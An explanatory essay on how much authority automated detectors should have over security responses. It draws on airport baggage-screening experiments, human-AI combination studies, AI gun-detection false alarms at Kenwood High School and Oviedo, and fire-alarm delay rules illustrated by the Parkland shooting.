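If screeners dismiss so many true alarms, an airport could stop letting them dismiss alarms at all. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared the options in two experiments with screeners at two international airports. Some screeners worked without a detector, some could clear its alarms on screen, and for others every alarm sent the bag to be searched.

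Automatic search gave the best detection but slightly raised the false alarm rate, to a level the researchers considered workable. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained the most from having any detector. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, and the detector helped them only with bare explosives.

The table combines rates from Huegli and colleagues' 2022 results to give a rough estimate of what is at stake. The figures for automatic search assume that screeners would treat unflagged bags just as they did in the experiment.

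| Outcome | Devices in trays | Devices in packed bags |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs flagged by the detector alone | 75% | 75% |
| Bombs found if screeners may clear alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found if every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless items searched if screeners may clear alarms | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless items searched if every alarm leads to a search | 18% | 13% |

For packed bags, automatic search would roughly double the number of bombs found and more than triple the number of harmless bags searched. The researchers favour it because a missed bomb is far worse than the delay from an unnecessary search. In their 2025 paper, they add that sending every flagged bag for further inspection gives staff a second chance to find a knife that screeners missed because a misplaced alarm distracted them. Screeners would still look at every image, since the detector misses some bombs and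 is not designed to find guns or knives.

CASRA recommends automatic search, or a firm instruction to search every flagged bag, whenever fewer than half of a detector's alarms are real. At the rate at which explosives turn up in airport bags, this covers every detector, including accurate ones. If 2% of bags contained an explosive, a detector that flags 80% of explosives and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless bags would be right in about a quarter of its alarms.

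CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags, but thinks airports could search 5% without more staff. The case for automatic search therefore depends on newer scanners, which may bring the false alarm rate below 5%.

The psychologist Adrian Schwaninger is an author of all four papers that report these airport experiments, so their findings are less independent than they look. The experiments also simulate only the X-ray stage and assume that the officer who opens the bag will find the bomb.

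The "automatic" rule still leaves the final decision to a person. It moves the decision from someone looking at the same image as the detector to that officer, who can open the bag and swab it. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a paper on American military and homeland security detectors, argues for such tiers in general, because several imperfect systems arranged in sequence can perform better than any one of them.

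The closest equivalent in a control room would be a rule that every alarm of a certain kind sends a guard to look or triggers a call to the keyholder. The experiments offer much less support for calling the police automatically, because an unnecessary armed response can get someone hurt, whereas an unnecessary bag search delays a traveller by a few minutes.

### Following a machine that has just failed

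An experiment at Georgia Tech suggests that operators who have recently seen a system fail may still not check it more carefully in an emergency. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had volunteers follow a guide robot to a meeting room and then staged a fire.

In the experiment described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, and the volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study's true purpose. In some runs, the robot first led the volunteer into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door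 they had entered through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then ran smaller trials with other kinds of failure. In some, an experimenter had told the volunteers that the robot was broken, and in others the robot pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 volunteers across all the trials followed the robot, 2 waited beside it, and 3 left by the marked exit, so 11 of the 16 people in the smaller trials followed it.

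The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The volunteers may instead have guessed that the fire was staged and seen no harm in playing along. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which builds on this work, concedes that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency for people who know they are in an experiment.

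However, playing along can't be the whole explanation. Participants in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency were just as safe, yet they stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Something about the smoke and the alarm seems to have changed people's behaviour.

The volunteers were also being led to safety themselves, whereas a control room operator checks a machine's output on behalf of others. Trained operators might well be more sceptical. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that operators will correct a system in a crisis just because they have seen it fail during routine work.

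### Whether the person or the machine is better alone

Bags and robots are narrow cases, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, and each measured how well people performed alone, how well a machine performed alone, and how well the two performed together.

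The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combinations of people and machines beat people alone by 0.64, but they were 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So a hospital that used to rely on a guard would probably gain from giving the guard a good detector, but if the detector is already more accurate than the guard, letting the guard overrule it may make the results worse.

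The results also depended heavily on which of the two was better alone.

| Situation | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| The person is better alone | 0.46 better |
| The machine is better alone | 0.54 worse |
| The task is to choose between fixed options | 0.27 worse |
| The task is to create something | 0.19 better, but could be chance |

One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the machine 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine, which would explain why adding people to the machine raised accuracy on the birds and lowered it on the reviews.

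This fits the baggage experiments quite well. Screeners who could recognise a complete bomb improved the detector's results, and those who could not see a bomb inside a kettle made them worse. The finding also gives some support to Matusek's position, because people would make good reviewers of ambiguous events if they judge them better than software does. It would count against human review once the software became better than the operators.

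A small study of subway baggage screening suggests that human reviewers may add less as machines improve. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students work with simulated detectors that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With a simple danger-or-safe alarm, adding a person raised sensitivity, a measure of how well a system separates dangerous bags from harmless ones, by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively. With a more detailed alarm that also indicated uncertainty, students using the best detector did worse than the detector alone.

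Only 18 students supplied usable data, six for each detector, so these numbers are uncertain. Zhou also excluded a participant whose accuracy fell below the machine's, reasoning that he had probably misunderstood or ignored the instructions. That may be true, but such a study should include reviewers who make the results worse than the machine's alone.

The students also rated a version that hid every bag the detector had judged safe. Those with the 90% detector liked this version best, although the detector's settings meant they would never see about one dangerous bag in ten. Hill recommends the same arrangement for routine alarms. The students' preference suggests that operators may be comfortable with automatic closing without knowing how many threats it misses.

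The 2024 analysis has limits. Results varied enormously between experiments, few tasks resembled those in a control room, and an average accuracy score doesn't account for the different amounts of harm done by a missed attacker and a needless patrol. The analysis also covers older systems, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 more recent papers and found much the same. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.35.

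The 2026 paper found better results where people and machines handled separate parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 finding is still tentative because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. AI agents also did most of the paper's searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

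### Conditions for useful review

Supporters of human review can reasonably reply that these experiments gave reviewers little chance to catch mistakes. The screeners looked at the same picture as the machine for a few seconds and had no way to find out more. Review should work better when the reviewer has independent information, enough time, practice on realistic threats and the authority to disagree. However, researchers have tested some of these conditions much more than others.

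The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers the means to judge independently. Screeners dismissed fewer true alarms and missed fewer unflagged bombs when the devices were in separate trays than when they were in bags, and the assignment to trays or bags was random. That shows the value of a clearer view, which is not quite the same as another source of information. None of the airport experiments measured how much a second camera, a delivery schedule or a telephone call would help.

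The effect of giving reviewers more time remains largely untested. The 2022 and 2025 experiments allowed everyone 15 seconds per image and Zhou allowed 9, so none of them shows whether screeners would have caught more with a minute. Extra time may not help someone who cannot tell a bomb from a harmless object, but it could help an operator who can use it to phone the site.

The evidence on whether practice helps screeners catch a detector's mistakes is indirect. Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that experienced screeners needed less help from the detector, but people who stay in the job may have been better to begin with. CASRA points to several studies in which computer-based training improved screeners' detection. But finding bombs is a different skill from noticing when a detector is wrong, and in 2025 Huegli and colleagues still listed training in handling the detector's alarms as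 a question for future research.

None of these experiments varied the reviewers' authority to disagree with the machine. The screeners could reject any alarm with a click, and no supervisor asked them why. At work, a screener who sends too many bags for search holds up the queue, and an operator who cancels an alarm that turns out to be real may lose their job. Either pressure could change what a reviewer does with a doubtful alarm, even if the procedure leaves the decision to them.

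## Who should decide to call the police or lock down a building?

In October 2025, school safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, used their authority to cancel a false automated gun alert within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police arrived anyway and drew their guns on a group of teenagers.

The alert came from software that looks for guns in video from ordinary security cameras. When an object near a person resembles a gun, the software sends the picture to people who decide whether it is one. Two of the main suppliers are ZeroEyes and Omnilert. Baltimore County Public Schools introduced Omnilert in 2023 and connected it to more than 7,000 cameras, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

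### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He told The Banner that he had been eating Doritos and had put the empty bag in his pocket (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). The times below come from the district's statement, except 7:21, which comes from a lawsuit he and three friends filed in November 2026, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

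| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software flags the student. Omnilert's staff judge that the picture shows a gun and forward it. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police officer who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. He calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. |
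| 7:21 pm | The police send officers (alleged). |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The students allege that at least six police cars pulled up and that officers, several with guns drawn, made all four of them kneel, then handcuffed and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). No court has yet tested these claims, but nobody disputes that the police found no weapon.

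CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation of the alert after the search, but the district's timeline contradicts this. The order matters because if the reviewers had cancelled the alert only after the search, the lesson would be that they were too slow.

People checked the picture twice before 7:07 and came to opposite conclusions. Omnilert's staff thought it showed a gun, and the company's spokesman told The Banner that it still looks like one to most people, even when they know it isn't. The district's reviewers saw that it was not a gun. A school that buys "human review" therefore needs to know who will do the reviewing.

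### Who else could call the police

The district's procedure gives the decision to its safety office. Reviewers there notify the police if they validate an alert. If they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Other staff receive the alerts only for awareness.

The Banner reported that the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education found that fifteen people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. According to the students' complaint, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert. All fifteen could therefore see a picture of a supposed gunman before the district's own reviewers had ruled on it.

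The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

The students make a harsher claim, that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. But the inspector general found that the principal missed the notice, and nobody can override a decision without knowing about it. The inspector general's finding is better supported at present.

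It is also unclear how well the principal knew the rule. The district first told reporters that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central safety staff. It told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance records, so the inspector general could not confirm this. A principal who has never learned that an alert is for information only might reasonably call the police after seeing a picture of a gun.

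Nobody stopped the response after the principal's call. The students allege that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Their lawyer asks why none of the ten police recipients told the officers who were on their way that the alert was false. By then the officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which did not mention the review. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

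The superintendent said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that a person has to verify a threat before the police can respond. The official route did require this, but a telephone call bypassed it. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", which is a sensible aim, but no setting in its software can stop a principal from phoning a police officer. The software shouldn't prevent this anyway, because a principal who sees a real gun must be able to call for help.

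The long list of recipients also had an advantage, because another recipient could have acted if nobody in the safety office had answered at 7:04 or if the reviewers had cancelled an alert about a real gun. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing, and train executive staff and police twice a year.

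The district could go further and withhold the picture from awareness-only recipients until its reviewers have decided. This would probably have prevented the Kenwood call. In a real attack, it would delay the principal's warning by up to two minutes, unless the software released the picture whenever the reviewers did not respond within a few seconds.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the system, reasoning that it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because the doorbell study by Jain and colleagues found that two models' recommendations varied with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods that the prompts never mentioned. A proper test would compare false alarm rates for students of different races, but the press accounts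 of the investigation do not mention one.

### How many alerts need the police

District staff have received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required them to notify the police, according to the inspector general. That rate is close to the one in the invented example at the start, in which about 1% of alerts were real.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit counts the other 99% as false positives. That may be a slight overcount, because an alert about a police officer's holstered or drawn gun would be a correct detection. But such an alert needs no response either, so the overcount makes little difference to whether software should call the police.

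The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day across the county. He is not neutral, but the figure is consistent with thousands of alerts over two years. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that is roughly one false alarm per camera every two years, a very low rate for a camera. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested on accident prediction would have raised dozens a day, although their task was much broader and their clips were busier. Even so, a system that sent every alert straight to the police would make about 12 needless calls a day and fewer than one useful call a week.

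If Omnilert's staff check every alert as they did at Kenwood, more than 99% of the pictures they approve show nothing that requires the police, so the district's own reviewers do most of the useful filtering.

### The clarinet at Oviedo

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a boy at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, who was holding a clarinet like a rifle. He had dressed up as a military character from a Christmas film for a dress-up day. He wore camouflage and a tactical vest, according to a police report obtained for WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). The school went into lockdown. An officer searched classrooms for a gunman until dispatchers looked at the image again and told him the weapon might be a band instrument. He found the boy in the band room, where students were hiding.

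Accounts differ on what started the lockdown. The principal told families that the school had an automated threat-detection system and that the boy's behaviour had "triggered the Code Red to activate" (quoted in WKMG News 6, *Student holding instrument like a gun prompts automated system*, 2025). *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the lockdown as automatic, but it is weak evidence because the OECD labels the text as AI-generated.

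The fullest account of the lockdown over a clarinet is The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). ZeroEyes told the newspaper that trained employees review alerts before the company sends them. Its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, denied that the company had made an error and said it was better to dispatch the police than not. He was defending someone's judgement, so a reviewer very probably looked at the clarinet and passed the alert on.

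The newspaper does not report who or what then started the lockdown. An administrator may have ordered it, or the school may have set its system to lock down whenever ZeroEyes approved an alert. So both accounts can be true, and "automatic" may describe only the last step.

In Oviedo, Florida, the reviewer was wrong and the correction came only after the lockdown had begun, but it reached the officer before he found the boy. At Kenwood, in Maryland, the correction was made 17 minutes before the police arrived but never reached them.

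ZeroEyes' reviewers also lean towards approval on purpose. Alaimo says school officials and police chiefs want the alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied these systems, criticises the same tendency, arguing that anyone told that a computer has detected a gun, and that seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling it a weapon. But the airport screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so reviewers do not always accept the machine's alarms. The consequences reviewers face for each kind of mistake probably matter as much as automation bias.

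The reviewer was also unaware that students had come in costume, which everyone at the school knew. The reviewer might have learned this with one call to the front office. Local staff should therefore be well placed to correct a distant reviewer, provided that the procedure gives them time before the doors lock.

### Guns that no camera sees

Human review of alerts cannot catch a gun that the system misses. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired 10 shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing one student and wounding another before shooting himself. The school's AI weapons detection system, Omnilert, raised no alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* quotes the company's explanation that there were cameras at the location, but the gun was not in view of any camera running the detection software.

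A survivor has sued Omnilert. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that the company blames the district's decision about which cameras should run the software. The company also says the same camera later raised alerts when police officers drew their guns. If so, the detector could recognise a gun in plain view, and the weakness was its coverage. The district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and installed another detection system in its middle and high schools.

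No division of authority between people and software would have helped at Antioch. But the case shows that the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nobody has a gun under a jacket, so staff should stay watchful even when the system detects nothing.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a CurvePoint system meant to detect hidden weapons without cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that resemble a weapon. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the system had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the result was not close to that, and the school switched the system off. CurvePoint replied that the school had been a test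 site, not an operational deployment.

Even 95% accuracy would have been poor for a main security system. If 1,500 people entered each morning and the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, staff would have to deal with 75 false alarms before lessons began.

Some schools accept far more false alarms than that when the response is mild. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that walk-through scanners in 27 Baltimore City high schools raise an alert on about 30% of 14,000 morning entries, nearly always for something like a laptop or a drink container. That is around 155 alerts per school per day. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year, though officials think they deter students from bringing any. A member of staff can presumably settle such an alert by looking in a bag, as at an airport, but the same false alarm rate would be absurd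 if each alert summoned the police.

Hempfield sensibly tested its new detector on its own students and doors before relying on it, and kept its existing walk-through detector in the meantime.

### The case for speed

Supporters of automatic escalation argue that review takes time when people may be dying. At Kenwood the review took up to two minutes, and by the students' account the first officer arrived two minutes after dispatch. If the attack had been real and software had called the police directly, they might have arrived in about two minutes instead of up to four. This could save lives in an attack that lasts several minutes, but would make little difference in one that lasts 17 seconds.

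The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023) reports Omnilert's claim that its software can already notify the police or lock doors by itself. ZeroEyes keeps its reviewers, but Undark reports that the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds. The airport screeners had up to 15 seconds for each image and still made many mistakes.

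Vendors also point to the guns they have found. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but in its statement to Undark, the total of more than 1,000 covered both fake and real guns. A fake gun can be worth investigating, but the total does not show how many attacks the company interrupted or how many false alerts its customers received. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions one district whose system identified six real firearms. Baltimore County officials say that Omnilert has helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement gives no examples.

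Undark found little or no empirical evidence that visual weapons detection systems have prevented shootings in real settings. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has published on the technology's limits, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes exist. The Florida district pays $250,000 for the service and would not disclose whether it has ever stopped a real threat.

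This doesn't show that the detectors fail. Attacks are so rare that a good system could run for years without one occurring, and a prevented shooting may never appear in the statistics. But a district could publish its alerts, cancellations, confirmed guns and response times without waiting for an attack, and readers could learn a lot from those figures about whether its software should act without human approval.

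On present evidence, the time saved does not justify letting software call the police directly. Baltimore County's figures imply more than 99 unnecessary calls for each useful one, any of which could bring armed officers face to face with a frightened teenager. Alaimo's remark that it is better to be safe than sorry leaves out the harm from false alarms. According to the lawsuit, one officer at Kenwood thanked the students for not running, because running would have been "a real problem".

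Automating lockdowns is easier to justify than automating calls to the police. A lockdown can take effect within seconds, when the police are still minutes away, and it does not by itself bring armed people into the building. However, the Oviedo lockdown came with a police search, and children hid when there was no gunman. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that false reports also cause alarm fatigue, which could slow people's response to a real one. Twelve lockdowns a day across a county would soon cause such fatigue.

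A school could instead alert the police immediately but mark the alert as unreviewed, so that officers set off while somebody checks the picture. With a review as quick as Kenwood's, officers a few minutes away would learn the result before they arrived. This would recover much of the time lost to waiting for the review, but it would depend on cancellations reliably reaching the officers in the cars, which did not happen at Kenwood.

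### Scoring the evidence before the call

The alarm industry's standard for scoring alarms, ANSI/TMA-AVS-01, is a compromise between calling the police for every alert and leaving each call to an operator's discretion. The operator grades the evidence from Level 0 (no call) to Level 4 (an apparent threat to life).

The emergency centre also learns the level, so it knows how strong the evidence is. The officers at Kenwood did not have this information. A cancelled alert would have been Level 0, and if the monitoring centre had already called the police, it would have had to contact them again to try to stop the response.

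The standard would fit schools badly without some changes. Much of its scale depends on whether anyone is on the premises, which is strong evidence of trouble in a locked shop but no evidence of it at a school after football practice. A school version would need to grade the weapon instead. The scale might rise from an object that resembles a gun, to a gun that a trained reviewer has confirmed, to a gun that someone is aiming or firing.

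The Monitoring Association's 2024 draft partly makes this distinction by listing someone presenting a weapon in a threatening way as an example of a Level 4 threat. In the Kenwood case, the inspector general described an unidentified item near the student's hip or pocket, which arguably falls short of that. Under the draft, the operator would have had reason to look further before treating it as an emergency. The clarinet case would have been classified as Level 4, because the boy held the instrument at his shoulder and appeared to aim it at a door.

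Calling the emergency centre directly at Level 4 is right for a real gunman, but at Oviedo it would have skipped the call to the school, which was most likely to reveal that the gunman was a child in costume. The operator could make both calls at once with little delay and pass on whatever the school said.

The standard would not have prevented the Kenwood call either, because it governs monitoring centres and the principal was not working for one. A school that adopted a scoring rule would have to extend it to everyone who receives alerts, for instance by asking them to tell the police whether anybody had reviewed the picture and what the review found. A dispatcher who heard "I don't know" could check with the safety office while the officers were on their way.

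The draft's 80% accuracy check is weak when threats are this rare. A centre that marked every gun alert in Baltimore County as Level 0 would easily pass the check while missing every real gun. Staged alerts would expose this if the school measured separately how often reviewers escalated staged guns and how often they dismissed harmless objects.

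## Who should decide to evacuate?

Automatic evacuation is an old practice that hardly anyone objects to, unlike automatic lockdowns and automatic police calls, which are new and contested. When a smoke detector trips, the alarm sounds and people leave the building before anyone knows whether there is a fire.

Many American buildings follow NFPA 72, the National Fire Protection Association's fire alarm code. Under the 2016 edition, the alarm must by default sound within 10 seconds of a detector's activation, and the vast majority of systems work this way (Rietz, 2017, *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*). For sprinklers, up to 100 seconds may pass between the first flow of water and the alarm, a delay that reduces nuisance alarms (NFPA Journal, 2022).

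### Three minutes to look for a fire

The code also permits a delay called the positive alarm sequence, which gives staff a short time to investigate:

1. A detector activates. The control unit signals to staff, but the building alarm stays silent.
2. Somebody must acknowledge the signal at the control unit within 15 seconds, or the building alarm sounds.
3. Once somebody has acknowledged it, trained staff have up to 180 seconds to find the cause.
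4. If there is no fire, they reset the system and nobody has to leave. If they have not reset it after 180 seconds, the building alarm sounds.
5. If a different detector activates in the meantime, the building alarm sounds without waiting for them.

This is a veto window, meaning that the evacuation starts unless staff stop it. It therefore goes ahead if nobody is at the desk or if a guard gets lost on the way to the detector.

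The reason for this default action is that fires grow quickly. Fire engineers compare the time before smoke or heat makes escape impossible with the time people need to get out, which is

time needed = detection + warning + reaction + walking out.

Suppose smoke blocks the only corridor 8 minutes after a fire starts. The detector takes 1 minute to respond, people take 2 minutes to react to the alarm, and walking out takes 3. With an immediate alarm, everyone is out after about 6 minutes. A full positive alarm sequence can delay the alarm by up to 195 seconds, so the last people could be 75 seconds too late. A growing fire would probably trip another detector before then, so the fifth step is very important. If the alarm needed someone's approval, an absent guard could delay it indefinitely.

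NFPA 72 does allow presignal, which is close to approval before action. The signal goes to a constantly attended place, such as a control room, and the general alarm can wait until a person activates it. The code sets no time limit on that wait. Rietz reports that presignal is rare and suggests that airports and large convention centres might use it, because emergency staff are close by and an evacuation could itself harm a large crowd.

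The local authority that enforces the code must approve either kind of delay. The positive alarm sequence suits a theatre where stage fog could trip a detector, and the theatre can switch the sequence off when the building is empty. Hospitals can also limit some alarms to staff, since a patient in surgery cannot get up and leave. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies* describes alarms that alert only the staff in operating rooms and emergency departments, while cafeterias and waiting areas have public alarms.

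The human role in the positive alarm sequence is less precisely defined than the timer. The 2016 code requires "trained personnel" but does not define the term. Rietz thinks they should know the building, the detectors and the sequence well enough to make a sound decision within three minutes, and he admits that this is a lot to ask. He also argues that an owner whose system raises too many false alarms should repair it rather than delay its alarms. School gun detection suppliers instead rely on human reviewers to filter out the software's many mistakes.

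### A fire alarm during a shooting

The default action makes sense only if people are safer outside. On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, and his shots set off the fire alarm. The times below come from the state's official investigation, the Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School Public Safety Commission's *Initial Report*.

| Time (pm) | What happened in and around Building 12 |
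|---|---|
| 2:21:38 | The gunman fires his first shots, on the first floor. |
| 2:22:39 | The fire alarm sounds. |
| 2:22:50 | Two assistant principals reach the alarm panel in another building. |
| 2:22:57 | The alarm stops. The second-floor corridor is now empty. |
| 2:23:14 | Well over 100 students are in the third-floor corridor. |
| 2:23:36 | The gunman reaches the second floor. |
| 2:24:32 | He opens fire on the third floor. |
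| 2:24:54 | A campus monitor calls a Code Red, the signal to lock down, over the school radio. |
| 2:25:22 | An assistant principal reaches the public address system, the earliest he could have announced the Code Red. |

The alarm went off without anyone pulling a handle. The detectors sent beams of light along the corridors, and muzzle flash, gun smoke or dust from the ceiling tiles interrupted a beam.

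People on the second floor heard gunfire first and hid. The gunman found their corridor empty and fired six rounds into classrooms without hitting anyone. On the third floor, many people heard only the fire alarm and walked out as they would in a drill. Most had taken cover by the time he arrived, but about 20 were still in the corridor. He shot ten people on that floor and killed six. Some could not get back into a classroom because the door had locked automatically behind them.

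The second floor was also closer to the shots, so the alarm was not the only difference between the floors. But the commission found that every teacher in the building who evacuated did so because the fire alarm was the first thing they heard. It concluded that this put students and staff at risk.

The detector worked correctly, but it could register only that something had blocked a beam of light, and the system had only one response.

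An assistant principal then made the same mistake. He saw "smoke or gas" on the panel and ordered an evacuation over the public address system, acting on the same information as the machine. Other staff had more information. A student told investigators that he had warned a campus monitor about a man with a gun, in an encounter that began about 40 seconds before the alarm sounded. The monitor died in the attack, and the commission could not establish why he had not called a Code Red.

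The school had no written Code Red policy and had held no drills in the preceding year. Its security supervisor believed that anyone could call a Code Red, while another monitor thought he should report to his superiors and let them decide. More than three minutes passed between the first shot and the first Code Red call. Even a prompt announcement might not have reached everyone, because the corridors had no loudspeakers.

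The commission noted that an alarm with no delay "is not a preferred practice". A positive alarm sequence might have helped at Parkland, but only with a lot of luck. The panel was in the office of the school's police deputy, who was already outside. The assistant principals went to it because they had heard the alarm, so a quieter signal in the empty office could easily have gone unanswered for 15 seconds, which would have ended the delay. Dust or smoke might also have ended it by tripping another detector. If neither had happened, staff would have had until about 2:25:50 to investigate, nearly a minute after the Code Red call, but the assistant principal's evacuation order would still have undone the benefit.

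A stairwell camera recorded the gunman loading his rifle, and a gun detector connected to it might have raised an alert a few seconds before the first shot. But the fire alarm would still have sounded a minute later, and people would have had one signal to hide and another to leave. A building with both systems needs a rule, set in advance, for which alert takes priority.

Attackers can also exploit the default of evacuating when an alarm sounds. In 1998, two boys at Westside Middle School in Arkansas set off the fire alarm and shot at the people who came out.

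After the Parkland shooting, the school checked alarms before acting on them. When a student pulled the fire alarm on the second day of the new school year, administrators quickly established there was no fire and did not evacuate, according to WJCT. WUSF's *False Fire Alarms Triggering Bad Memories At Parkland School* (2018) reports five false alarms at the school in the first month of term. Checking was reasonable in the circumstances, but someone has to set the 180-second limit for an improvised check.

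### Out, in or behind a locked door

The right movement depends on what the danger is and where it is.

| Danger | Usual first movement | What the wrong movement does |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the building | Out, by a clear exit | Staying exposes people to smoke |
| Attacker in the building | Away if the route is clear, otherwise behind a locked door and out of sight | A general evacuation fills the corridors with targets |
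| Chemical release outdoors | Inside, with windows closed and ventilation off | An evacuation takes people into the gas |
| Chemical release indoors | Out, then upwind | Sealing the building keeps people in with the gas |

A smoke detector cannot distinguish between most of these. Software with cameras, gas sensors and microphones could do better, but it would have to locate the danger as well as identify it. An alert that identified a chemical correctly but placed it on the wrong side of a wall could send everyone the wrong way.

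Britain's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, broadly covers premises where at least 200 people may be present at once and events where at least 800 are expected. Section 5, in *Public protection requirements* (2025), requires the person responsible to have appropriate procedures in place, so far as is reasonably practicable, to reduce the risk of physical harm from a terrorist attack. As well as evacuation, the procedures cover moving people to a safer place inside (which the Act calls invacuation), lockdown, and giving people information.

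ProtectUK, the official British source of counter-terrorism advice, defines lockdown as securing premises so that people cannot enter or leave. Lockdown can therefore conflict badly with evacuation. A locked door that keeps an attacker out of a concert hall may also trap the audience inside with a fire, so staff need to know which doors to lock and how to release them.

The Act describes procedures for "individuals working on the premises" to follow when there is reason to suspect an attack, but it does not require a machine or a named officer to decide whether to evacuate. A camera alert could presumably give staff reason to suspect an attack, and they could use software to lock the doors. However, an automatic lockdown alone would not satisfy a duty that also covers getting people out, and the wording implies that staff will know what to do.

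The main duties were not yet in force and had no announced start date when the Home Office last updated its guidance, *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), in May 2026. There is therefore no record of how venues have carried out the duties or whether their procedures work.

### Two failures in Los Angeles

A city evacuation normally starts only when an official orders it, whereas a fire alarm starts one without waiting for anyone to decide. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which killed more than 30 people, exposed faults in both the software that sends alerts and the human decisions that come before them.

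On 9 January at 3:56 pm, nearly 10 million people in Los Angeles County received an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire that was meant only for people near Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills, in the west of the county. In California, a warning tells people to get ready to leave, and an order tells them to leave. The message, reproduced in an oversight letter from the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia (2025), announced a warning "for your area" without naming the area or the fire. A person in Long Beach could not tell from the text that they had received it by mistake.

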